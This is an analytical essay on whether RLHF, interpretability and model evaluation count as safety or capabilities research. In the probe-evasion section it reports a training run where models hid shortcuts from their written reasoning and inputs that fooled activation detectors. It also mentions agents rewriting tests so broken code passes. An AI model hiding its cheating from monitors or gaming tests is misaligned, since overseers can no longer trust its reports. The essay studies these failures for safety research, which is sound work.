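RLHF is hard to classify as either safety or capabilities research. It began as alignment research, and within six years OpenAI had used it to build ChatGPT. Some people in AI safety count it among the field's few practical successes, while others think it helped start a dangerous race.

### How the method works

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to choose between pairs of outputs because they found that people compare outputs more consistently than they score them. In its modern form, the method has three steps:

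1. People look at two outputs, *a* and *b*, and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each output a number *r*, so that the numbers predict people's choices.
3. Developers train the original model to produce outputs with higher rewards, and penalise it for drifting too far from where it started.

The second step uses this formula, where exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) to the power *x*:

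P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))))

If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as *a*'s lead grows. Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. One unit of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

Suppose someone asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Answer *a* says no and advises calling an ambulance, and answer *b* says yes. The reward model gives *a* 2.0 and *b* 0.5. From the gap of 1.5, it predicts an 82 per cent chance that a rater will choose *a*. Training reduces the model's error, which is the negative natural logarithm of the chance it gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater picks *a*, the error is 0.20 and training moves the two rewards slightly further apart. If the rater picks *b*, the error is 1.70 and training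 pushes the rewards closer together, about four and a half times as strongly.

This formula depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, so adding ten to every reward would not change the result. A reward model can therefore rank one answer above another, but it has no natural threshold for a safe enough answer.

In the third step, the developers try to raise the following score for each answer *y*:

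score(*y*) = *r*(*y*) − β × ln(*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*))

Here *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model now gives answer *y*, *p*₀(*y*) is the probability before this step, and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.02 and *a* is 200 words long. If training has made each word 1.5 times as likely, the penalty is 0.02 × 200 × ln(1.5), or about 1.6, enough to cancel *a*'s lead over *b*.

Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates people's judgement, and a model trained too hard to maximise the predicted reward will find outputs that score well only because the reward model is wrong. Christiano and his colleagues saw an early case of this in the video game Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played endless rallies. They concluded that people need to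 keep giving feedback as the agent changes.

### From a backflip to ChatGPT

The 2017 experiments used Atari games and simulated robots. Raters compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. From 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a movement that is hard to specify with a formula.

Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for the work. They wanted to use reinforcement learning on tasks without a clear score, such as cleaning a table, and they thought that communicating people's real objectives to AI systems would help with worries about misalignment. The method also improved performance from the start. In a driving game, raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars, and the agent trained on their feedback did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score.

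OpenAI then applied the method to language models, at first for narrow tasks such as summarising text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to almost anything customers asked for. The researchers started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to some prompts and ranked the model's answers to others. Each ranking covered four to nine answers and so gave up to 36 comparisons. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate the written answers, then trained it further using a reward model based on the rankings, and called the result InstructGPT.

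They tested InstructGPT at three sizes. Raters preferred the answers of the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to those of the full GPT-3, with 175 billion. The largest InstructGPT did better still. The last column below shows raters' preferences as gaps in reward, calculated with the formula for the second step.

| InstructGPT (175 billion) compared with | Raters preferred InstructGPT (per cent) | Gap in reward |
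|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt | 71 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3 after imitation training only | 73 | 1.0 |

By this measure, a good prompt closed about half of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT without any training. This fits OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which says the training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. The training used less than 2 per cent of the computing power and data used in pretraining, so it is unlikely to have taught the model much that was new.

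Some abilities got worse. These are scores for the largest models without worked examples in the prompt, each on its benchmark's own scale:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading that requires arithmetic (DROP) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| Reading, with some unanswerable questions (SQuADv2) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
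| Choosing a sensible ending to a description (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

This was an alignment tax, and the researchers reduced it by continuing to train the model on pretraining text during RLHF. With worked examples in the prompt, the model then lost only two points on DROP and none on SQuADv2. They wanted a low tax because companies might otherwise prefer unaligned models that scored better.

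The safety results were mixed too. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but was more toxic when prompted to be biased. It showed no clear improvement on tests of social bias. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result could not be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told raters to reward admissions of uncertainty.

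When training InstructGPT, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first, even when a user asked for something harmful, and left refusals for later work. It acknowledged that a model that follows instructions better may be easier to misuse. In January 2022 it made InstructGPT the default for its customers and described this as the first use of its alignment research in a product. ChatGPT followed in November, and by one estimate it had 100 million monthly users two months later.

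### Later training methods

Developers have since changed nearly every part of this procedure. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes three methods that don't need a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023. It treats the model's change in behaviour as the reward, so that *r*(*y*) in the preference formula becomes β × ln(*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*)). To fit people's choices, developers make preferred answers more likely, relative to the starting model, than rejected ones. Identity policy optimisation also learns from pairs of answers, but doesn't assume that people's choices follow a reward formula. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation needs only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable, rather than pairs.

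Companies also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programs that must pass tests. This training helped produce today's reasoning models. Another AI model may also do some of the judging that people once did. Training after pretraining now usually has several stages, and learning from human preferences is only one of them.

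These changes help to separate the parts of RLHF. DPO keeps the human preferences and drops the reinforcement learning, while training on checkable answers keeps the reinforcement learning and drops the preferences. The preferences are therefore the main place to look for the alignment part of RLHF, because reinforcement learning optimizes for whatever reward developers supply. An agent that rewrites a test so that its broken program passes is doing much the same thing as the Pong player, even though no human rater is involved.

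### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF in an essay in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people rate what a system does and train it to do what they rate highly. This may fail when people can't tell good actions from bad ones, and he wanted researchers to work on that problem. But before 2017, most people he talked to thought that training AI with human judgements was too expensive to be worth considering. He developed RLHF partly to remove this objection.

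He also argues that a field should solve real problems one at a time. It is hard to interest people in a speculative flaw in RLHF if nobody has built RLHF. RLHF also shares parts with more ambitious proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge.

Christiano thought RLHF wasn't yet very important to companies' profits, since imitation training worked nearly as well. He expected it to become more important, but thought others would have developed it by then anyway. His "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, though not the top ten, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He compared holding back RLHF to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones.

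### What was ChatGPT worth?

Oliver Habryka replied that he was "very confused" by the claim that RLHF mattered so little to profits. He considered RLHF the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same work. Among labs focused on capabilities, only Anthropic had built its own RLHF system by then, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

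Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a free, convenient chat service and the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also thought that training models to imitate good conversations would have had a similar effect, and that the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT would have found RLHF or something equally good without him.

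The two were closer on the total than they first seemed. Habryka was counting all AI investment in 2023, which he estimated at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had raised this by 2 to 5 per cent. He guessed that without its release AGI would arrive one to four weeks later, and Habryka guessed eight to 16 weeks. Habryka's figure was higher partly because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending. He also worried that more companies would join the race.

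They disagreed more about how much of this to attribute to RLHF. Habryka attributed half or more of ChatGPT's impact to it, which on his figures would be at least four to eight weeks. Both looked at two OpenAI models from 2022, one trained to imitate answers that people rated highly and the other trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the difference was real but modest. Another participant found ChatGPT much better at dialogue than the imitation model, though OpenAI may have changed other things between the two.

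Ouyang and colleagues' results count somewhat against Christiano here. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the imitation-trained model 73 per cent of the time, and more than half of its lead over GPT-3 came from the steps after imitation. But the study used an older model and a different set of answers to imitate, and a blind comparison doesn't show how many people would have signed up for a slightly worse chatbot.

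Habryka's better evidence is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in early 2023, which sometimes insulted and threatened users. Habryka thought Microsoft had probably trained it without RLHF and concluded that the alternatives to RLHF weren't good enough to sell. A company can tolerate a slightly less helpful chatbot much more easily than one that threatens its customers. Christiano replied that Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly, since it also repeated itself in ways that earlier imitation-trained models didn't. Neither of them knew how Microsoft had trained it, so the case can't show whether a chatbot needed RLHF to be good enough to sell.

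### What would have happened without it

One commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference to alignment, and if they wouldn't have, he was responsible for the gain in capabilities. Christiano replied that most research only makes things happen sooner, and that this can matter a great deal.

His reply works if the benefits and the harms arrive at different times. Suppose RLHF would have come two years later without him. Safety researchers would have lost two years of experience with it. Companies would have lost little in the first of those years, because they had no language models good enough to sell. He says he was working on RLHF before it mattered commercially, and others would have taken it up once it did. The argument is weaker for work done closer to the first profitable chatbot, so it applies much better to the 2017 paper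 than to InstructGPT.

But RLHF may also have affected how soon good language models arrived. Dario Amodei has said that the whole reason for scaling up OpenAI's language models was that the early ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. If so, part of RLHF's effect on capabilities came before any customer used it, and an estimate based on ChatGPT's sales would miss that part. Christiano partly agrees. He thinks the strongest argument that safety researchers did harm is that they helped train language models, and that RLHF itself is a weaker example.

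In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks the main danger of artificial superintelligence is the destructive power it would give to whoever controls it, even if it never escapes human control. RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the press to accept, and he expects later alignment methods to make more dangerous systems acceptable too. He calls such work "market-supplied safety" because companies have their own reasons to pay for it. He would rather people strengthened institutions and defences outside AI companies.

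But if the market supplies alignment, it would probably have supplied RLHF before long, as Christiano claims. Nielsen's argument is therefore more useful as a guide to choosing what to work on now than as a criticism of Christiano's work in 2017. A researcher who makes a commercial chatbot more helpful today is doing work that a company would almost certainly pay someone else to do.

### How the four views classify RLHF

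If a researcher's aim determines whether work is safety or capabilities research, Christiano's work was safety research, because he wanted to make progress on alignment. Someone who uses the same method only to sell more subscriptions is doing capabilities research. The 2017 paper is harder to classify because it gives both kinds of aim, and its six authors may have ranked them differently. Under Kokotajlo's definition, the paper could count as a case of mixed goals, but leaving the founding paper of RLHF unclassified would be awkward.

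Judging RLHF by its effects gives different answers depending on what counts as capability. InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on the reading and translation benchmarks but made things up less often, so by these measures RLHF looks like safety research that reduced capability. If raters' preferences measure capability, RLHF increased it enormously. Hendrycks and his colleagues would have reason to count those preferences, since scores on preference benchmarks rise with general capability across models. The toxicity results also got better or worse depending on what the user asked for. No test of the model could have detected a race between Google and Microsoft, the effect Habryka cares about most.

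RLHF gives more support than most research to the view that safety and capabilities can't be separated, but only to that view's claims about cause and dependency. It made models easier to sell, and people built larger models partly in order to use it. It gives less support to the claim that "aligned" and "capable" mean the same thing, because a single property wouldn't have forced Ouyang and colleagues to choose between helpfulness and harmlessness when a user asked for something dangerous. They put helpfulness first in training, but asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests.

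A rough line between safety and capabilities research would have worked for a funder in 2017, when RLHF was an unproven idea with a plausible use in alignment and no foreseeable product. It works less well now because "RLHF research" covers both refusal training and making a chatbot more pleasant. Christiano himself rejects the idea that improving RLHF is automatically alignment research. He wants people to justify each project by an alignment failure it would address, such as a model that knows something and doesn't tell its users. He also favors work on tasks whose results people can't easily judge and on failures too rare to show up in ordinary training. A funder could use these criteria to decide which applications to read first.

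### One method, two sets of instructions

The medical objection that best fits RLHF is that a single operation can have two uses, since developers can use RLHF to train a model to refuse requests or to write better advertisements. Buchanan's reply that the two uses remain distinct also applies quite well. An outsider can find out which use a team is making of RLHF by reading the instructions it gave its raters. These instructions are better evidence than the team's motives because they helped determine what the model learned. By that test, InstructGPT's training was mainly about usefulness, even though an alignment team ran it.

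The comparison fails where a single instruction to raters serves both safety and capability. A rater who prefers a true answer to a false one makes the model safer to rely on and more valuable to customers. RLHF is more like a vaccine in this respect. Doctors can call a vaccine a treatment and ignore the enhancement, because greater resistance to measles harms no one else, but people who worry about an AI race can't dismiss the extra usefulness so easily.

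Customers' expectations have also changed. In 2020, they expected a language model to ignore some instructions, so one that reliably followed them would have seemed an improvement. After ChatGPT, ignoring instructions looked like a defect. A team that fixes this today can plausibly call its work a repair, although the training might be almost identical to what OpenAI did in 2022.

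## Interpretability as a test case

Unlike RLHF, interpretability research doesn't have to change the model. Working out how a network stores the names of cities, for example, leaves it as safe and as capable as before. Whether such work counts as safety research depends largely on how people use the findings, and some evidence about that has emerged since 2022.

### Two ways to read a network

A language model turns each word of its input into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them at every layer of the network. The activations change with every input, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed after training.

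A probe is a small program that tests a model's activations for one property, such as whether the model is stating a falsehood. Researchers train it on activations from labelled examples. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results and a constant. It then converts the total into a probability with the same formula that RLHF uses to turn the difference in reward between two answers into the probability that a rater prefers the first.

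Suppose a tiny network has activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe has weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −1 and a constant of −0.2. The weighted sum plus the constant is 0.6, so the probe's estimated chance of a falsehood is about 65 per cent. Real probes do this with thousands of activations. A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. To check whether it does, researchers can alter the activations the probe relies on and see if the network behaves differently.

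A probe finds only what its makers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is more open-ended. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a list of activations *x* as a sum of patterns:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each *f* is its strength in the current text. Training reduces the sum of the reconstruction error and a penalty on the total of the strengths. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so any one passage uses only a few of the many thousands of features. Another AI model can then read the passages where a feature is strongest and suggest a label for it, such as "pirate speech", though the label may be wrong.

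Experts disagree about how much of a network they can hope to understand. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in October 2026 that networks are more orderly than researchers think. For example, he found that a neuron in an early image-recognition network that responded to both cars and cats was detecting a V shape common to both. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered the argument little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model.

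### Induction heads and H3

The best-known case of capability spillover from interpretability began in 2022, when Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. If a novel has already mentioned Mrs Dalloway, an induction head makes "Dalloway" a more likely prediction the next time "Mrs" appears.

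Transformers can do this because they use a mechanism called attention, which compares each word with all the words before it. Attention takes a lot of computation for long texts, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. State space models avoid these comparisons by keeping a running summary of the text, but in 2022 they were much worse than transformers at language.

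In a December 2022 paper, Dan Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues tested state space models on small artificial tasks, one of them based on induction heads. The models had trouble recalling earlier words and comparing them with the current one. The researchers designed a new layer, H3, to do both, and credited Anthropic's work. For a text of *n* words, H3's computation grows with *n* log *n*, while attention's grows with *n*². If a text grows from 1,000 words to 100,000, the computation increases about 170-fold with H3 and 10,000-fold with attention.

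In this case, a safety-minded company's basic research helped other people design a faster kind of model, but it may not have helped much. Another of the team's tasks, recalling which items were paired, was already a familiar test of memory in neural networks, so the team might have found the weakness without Anthropic's research.

The safety researcher Lawrence Chan played down the H3 paper in a 2023 LessWrong discussion. He said researchers had credited interpretability for advances before, but as far as he knew, none had made it into state-of-the-art models or held up at larger scale. He acknowledged that a short run of failures is weak evidence, since few advances of any kind last, and that a single success could have a very large effect.

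Chan's reply is weaker in 2026. Dao and Albert Gu reused part of H3's design in Mamba, released in December 2023, and companies including Nvidia and IBM have since built large language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. These aren't the most capable models, and the leading companies don't publish their designs, so outsiders can't tell whether the best models use ideas from H3. Mamba also introduced important new ideas. Still, some of the spillover has lasted and reached commercial products, even if Anthropic's share of the credit is small.

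Interpretability had not done much for alignment by 2023 either. One participant in the same discussion could name only one new alignment method it had produced, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its activations. He thought the aims of the research explained the difference. Anthropic had tried to understand transformers in general, and general knowledge mostly helps capabilities, because more people work on them and they are easier to improve. The developers of the alignment method had tried to understand a model's values. He therefore wanted interpretability researchers to choose narrower targets.

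One reply is that narrow research may solve the problems it targets more quickly but is less likely to find problems nobody has thought of. That matters in a field worried about unexpected behaviour. But the comparison is still useful to funders who care about spillover, because they can tell before a project starts whether it concerns deception or how transformers work in general.

### Choosing what a model learns

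H3's designers used interpretability to improve a different kind of model. Goodfire wants to use it during training to control what a model learns. Its February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, calls this "intentional design" and compares adopting it to moving from selective breeding to genetic engineering.

The essay's example is a text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. To separate these two effects, Goodfire uses the gradient, the calculation that tells developers how to adjust a model to bring it closer to the target. It gives each feature of a sparse autoencoder a score:

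score of feature *i* = average over all words of *f*ᵢ × (*d*ᵢ · *g*)

Here *g* is the gradient at a given word, and *d*ᵢ · *g* measures how closely the feature's pattern lines up with *g*. A large score means the text is changing the model's use of that feature. The pirate text also affected features for encouraging language and for sentences that begin with "So", which are unrelated to arithmetic.

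A developer could then keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate talk. Deleting the pirate part of the gradient doesn't work, because the model still learns pirate talk another way. Goodfire says other algorithms do work, though so far mostly on fairly simple behaviour.

Goodfire expects two benefits from this method. Models would need fewer examples, because an expert could explain in a sentence what was wrong with an answer, which provides far more information than a score. Alignment would also improve, because a second model could check each training example against written principles and select which lessons to accept. This could help with "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure computer code, also misbehaves in unrelated ways.

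Both benefits come from the same step, selecting what the model learns. A developer who selects arithmetic gets a model that is better at math from the same data, and one who selects honesty over flattery gets a more trustworthy assistant. Goodfire predicts a "dramatically better return to scale", which is a plain forecast of capability spillover. It says it isn't trying to build general superintelligence and wants to speed up alignment because others are racing ahead, but other developers could use the method for different purposes.

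Goodfire's other work also serves varied purposes. Its publications list, *Research*, includes papers from April 2026 on finding new materials, explaining genetic variants and tracing undesirable behaviour to its source. Ai2, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported in September that Goodfire had used Ai2's openly published training data to find the individual examples behind a model's unwanted behaviour, and had tested fixes that kept the broader gains in capability.

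### Rewarding a model with its own features

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed example of Goodfire's approach. The team wanted to train a model to make fewer false claims in long answers. This is hard because someone has to check every claim, and an AI checker that searches the web is expensive. But a model's activations often contain some indication of whether a claim is true, even when the model expresses no doubt. The team tried to turn that indication into a reward.

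They used Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, and about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology, law and history.

1. Gemma answered the questions, and Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the claims with web search.
2. The team trained one probe to find factual claims in Gemma's activations and another to predict which claims Gemini would call false.
3. When the second probe suspected a claim, Gemma had to decide whether to maintain, retract or correct it.
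4. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's judgements, estimated whether the retraction or correction was a good one. Reinforcement learning then made good ones more likely. The reward also depended on whether the response was readable and on topic.

With the first two probes looking for false claims, and the other two choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction, the trained model produced 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original. The reduction has three sources:

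| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Seeing its own corrections makes the model more careful in the rest of the answer | 35 |
| The model corrects or retracts false claims that the probes catch | 13 |

Running the trained model without the probes would therefore give only the 10 per cent reduction. Adding the probes to the original model, with no further training, gave a reduction of roughly 30 per cent. The headline figure is for the trained model and the probes together, and a large part of it doesn't come from training.

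The detector also caught only 56 per cent of the trained model's false claims, and the model handled 42 per cent of those badly. About 15 per cent of the claims the detector flagged were true.

Training hardly changed the model's capabilities. The trained model scored within one point of the original on nine of ten standard benchmarks and lost two points on the tenth, a broad test of knowledge. It also made almost exactly as many factual claims per answer as before, so it hadn't simply become vaguer.

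The method may have much wider uses. Running the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that paying Gemini to judge everything would have cost about $344,000. The probes were also much better at picking out good corrections than Gemma was when asked to rate them itself. A cheap reward for tasks whose answers a computer can't check would let companies train many more skills. The team suggests using the method next to reduce flattery, which sounds like safety research, and to shorten a model's code and reasoning without hurting its performance, which sounds like capabilities research.

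### Could the model learn to fool the probe?

Critics' more basic worry is that training a model on a detector may teach it to evade the detector. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by deceiving people in a way the probe misses. In the second case, the developers can no longer detect the deception and may believe they have solved the problem. Some people in AI safety call training on a detector "the most forbidden technique", and several of them thought Goodfire was proposing it.

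Goodfire accepts that naive versions fail this way. In the hallucination experiment, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed text from the model being trained, so that model could earn rewards only by changing what it wrote, not by rearranging its own activations. Its text had to be readable and relevant. After training, the probes worked about equally well on the trained model's activations and on the frozen copy's, which suggests that the trained model hadn't learned to hide anything from them.

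This is encouraging, but Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results, so a model that learned to exploit Gemini's blind spots would have looked more truthful than it was. The team audited results by hand to reduce this risk. The frozen copy also lacks any intention that the new model acquired during training, so it may work well for judging false claims about biology and much less well for a model that has begun to plan something. Prasad and colleagues say that evasion might still appear with more training.

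The critics were divided on whether better methods could solve the problem. One argued that selecting parts of the gradient is safe only if researchers can interpret all of them, since training will push unwanted behaviour into the parts they don't understand. Another pointed to human compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so the brain seems to attach a reward to something like an internal belief. Most people don't learn to evade this as they grow older, which shows that such a system can be stable, but nobody knows how to build one into an AI model.

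Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a related case, a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces as it works through a problem. According to Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

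Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end. The number it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would have seen a slight improvement. In a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so penalizing the reasoning probably caused the change.

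Google's run doesn't directly test Goodfire's method, because it involved no probe. A model can leave an incriminating sentence out of its written reasoning and still take the shortcut. To evade a probe, it would have to change its activations, which may be harder. Google's run was also small and had no safeguard like Goodfire's frozen copy. But with a probe, too, a fall in detected offences may mean that the detector is failing.

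Luke Bailey and colleagues came closer to testing probes in 2024, when they found inputs that made models misbehave while the activations looked harmless to several kinds of detector. Because they searched for such inputs deliberately, their results show that evasion is possible, but not how often ordinary training would produce it.

Goodfire's answer is to use some interpretability tools in training and keep others for testing. The training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, whereas the tests before release can be slower and more thorough. Goodfire admits that this works only if the tools are different enough. Most of the successful ones rely on similar assumptions about how networks represent things, so a model that evades one may evade the others too.

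### Should researchers publish what they find?

The H3 paper prompted some interpretability researchers to ask in 2023 whether they should publish at all. Chan and Marius Hobbhahn, another safety researcher, thought there was no general answer. They wanted researchers to weigh how much each result would help alignment against how much it would help capabilities. They suggested sharing results with little potential for capabilities with everyone, and sharing riskier ones first with a few trusted people and organisations.

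They also made two points that complicate this test. A few publications will probably have most of the impact, so a researcher who has published five minor papers without causing harm has learned little about whether a major sixth paper would cause harm. And the tools that help alignment most will probably also help capabilities most, because both depend on understanding the network. If that is right, the test will be harder to apply to important work than to unimportant work.

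In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares supports interpretability research and thinks it is one of the best ways for many people to improve humanity's chances. But he expects that a field that understands AI well enough to make a difference will find major capability improvements before it can make AI safe. He therefore argues that researchers should stop publishing once they get close to such improvements. He would like researchers to share results instead within a network of people from several organisations who have promised not to use them to advance capabilities.

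Soares guessed that the field wasn't yet close to dangerous insights and that secrecy would slow its growth. He also said that anyone who wanted researchers to keep quiet should worry first about people who openly work on capabilities.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued for publishing openly. He thinks that alignment probably depends on getting good at interpretability, that researchers are still bad at it, and that they need a large academic field to improve. Such a field would include people excited about capabilities, and he accepts that some harm will result. He thinks researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities without adding to anyone's understanding of networks. But he considers indirect effects too hard to predict, and says that trying would paralyse people. He cares more about which projects people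 choose, since work that is too harmful to publish is usually not worth doing.

A commenter on Soares's post gave another reason for openness. If interpretability depends on one great insight, a small group could keep it secret with little downside. But if it depends on good software, interpretability will improve as cars did, through thousands of small changes by people who use it. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their models.

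Nanda's argument was stronger than Soares's for the field as it was in 2023, as Soares more or less said himself. They disagreed mainly about what to do after a breakthrough. Since then, a problem has appeared that neither of them focused on. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to find out how its AI had caused security breaches. OpenAI held the talks at least partly for safety reasons. But if a frontier company bought a leading interpretability laboratory and stopped it from publishing, people who build more powerful models would have access to findings that academics couldn't see, which is nearly the reverse of the network Soares wanted.

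### Glucose monitors and scanners

In medicine, the closest thing to interpretability is a diagnostic instrument. A scanner can find a tumour but doesn't treat it, and nobody asks whether buying one is treatment or enhancement. That question applies to how people use the results. Continuous glucose monitors, for example, give the same kind of reading to people with diabetes, who use them to avoid dangerously low blood sugar, and to healthy endurance athletes, who use them to decide when to eat. Cycling's governing body has banned riders from wearing them in races.

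Buchanan's distinction between a procedure and its uses also applies to a probe. A regulator could use a probe to check whether a model's outputs match what it internally represents as true, and a company could use the same probe to produce an easily computed reward for training. Classifying the probe as safety or capabilities research before knowing how someone is using it would be a mistake.

A patient with diabetes can get a good blood sugar reading by eating carefully for a day or two before an appointment. Doctors therefore also use HbA1c, a test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months and is much harder to influence at the last minute. Goodfire's plan to reserve some tools for testing follows the same idea. But doctors know from long experience how the two blood tests differ, while interpretability researchers don't yet know whether a model that gets a misleadingly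 good result on one of their tools would also get one on the rest.

Interpretability research differs from a medical scan in how widely its findings apply. A scan of one patient's liver usually helps only that patient. Anthropic's researchers looked inside their models and found something about transformers that people could use to design other networks, so their work was closer to physiology than to diagnosis.

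### What each view makes of it

If research is classified by its aim, interpretability includes several kinds of work. A researcher who only wants to understand networks is doing basic science, as Chris Olah's motives suggested. Someone building a deception detector is doing safety research. Fu, Dao and their colleagues wanted better language models, so H3 was capabilities research even though it drew on Anthropic's work. Goodfire says openly that its plan has both aims. Classifying research by aim handles these cases fairly well, but Anthropic's researchers could not have used it to foresee that their basic science might lead to H3.

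The hallucination experiment does well when judged by its measured effects, since false claims fell and benchmark scores barely changed. But a before-and-after test can't be applied to the induction heads paper, because Anthropic's researchers didn't change a model. Their work affected capabilities only when another team built a different model. A funder who relied on such tests would record no spillover from most basic interpretability research, even if it eventually caused a lot.

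Goodfire's method is the best support for the view that safety and capabilities are inseparable, because selecting what a model learns can serve either purpose. A commenter on Soares's post argued that effective alignment research is capability research almost by definition, because the power to steer a strong system is itself a capability. That may be true of steering, but reading a model's internal states is different. Using a probe to discover that a model is lying doesn't make the model better at anything, although its developers may later use the finding to improve it.

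A rough line between safety and capabilities research works if funders classify interpretability projects individually instead of treating the whole field as one or the other. They can readily treat a project on detecting deception as safety research, look harder at one that explains why a network design works, and ask for capability tests when a team wants to use its tools in training. This approach would have flagged the work on induction heads for closer review, but it probably shouldn't have stopped that work, since nobody in 2022 could have shown that the harm would outweigh what safety researchers learned.

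## Evaluation of AI models as a test case

Testing a model, like reading its activations, does not have to change it. But finding the most a model can do usually requires improving it first, so some research into how dangerous a model is closely resembles research into making it more capable.

### Ability and tendency

Capability tests measure the most a model can do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended server, while tendency tests measure what it usually does when it has a choice, such as whether it breaks into servers without permission. Gray Swan's cheating rates and Artificial Analysis's guessing rates come from tendency tests.

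Capability tests and tendency tests differ much as a driving test differs from a speed camera. The examiner finds out whether people can drive safely, and the camera helps to show whether they do. Learners nearly always want to pass, so an examiner can take failure as a sign of inability. But a model may have the skill and still fail because it refused, misread the instructions or gave up early. Refusing to write a computer virus is a good result on a tendency test, but someone testing the model's capability learns almost nothing from it.

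The two kinds of test therefore need nearly opposite conditions. Testers measuring capabilities remove obstacles, supply good tools and allow several attempts. Those measuring tendencies test the model as customers will use it and, ideally, prevent it from detecting that it is being tested.

Companies need both kinds of evaluation, since they can argue that a model is safe either because it can't do something dangerous or because it won't. The first argument is stronger, because it may still hold after a thief steals the model and removes its refusals. But companies can rely on it less as models improve.

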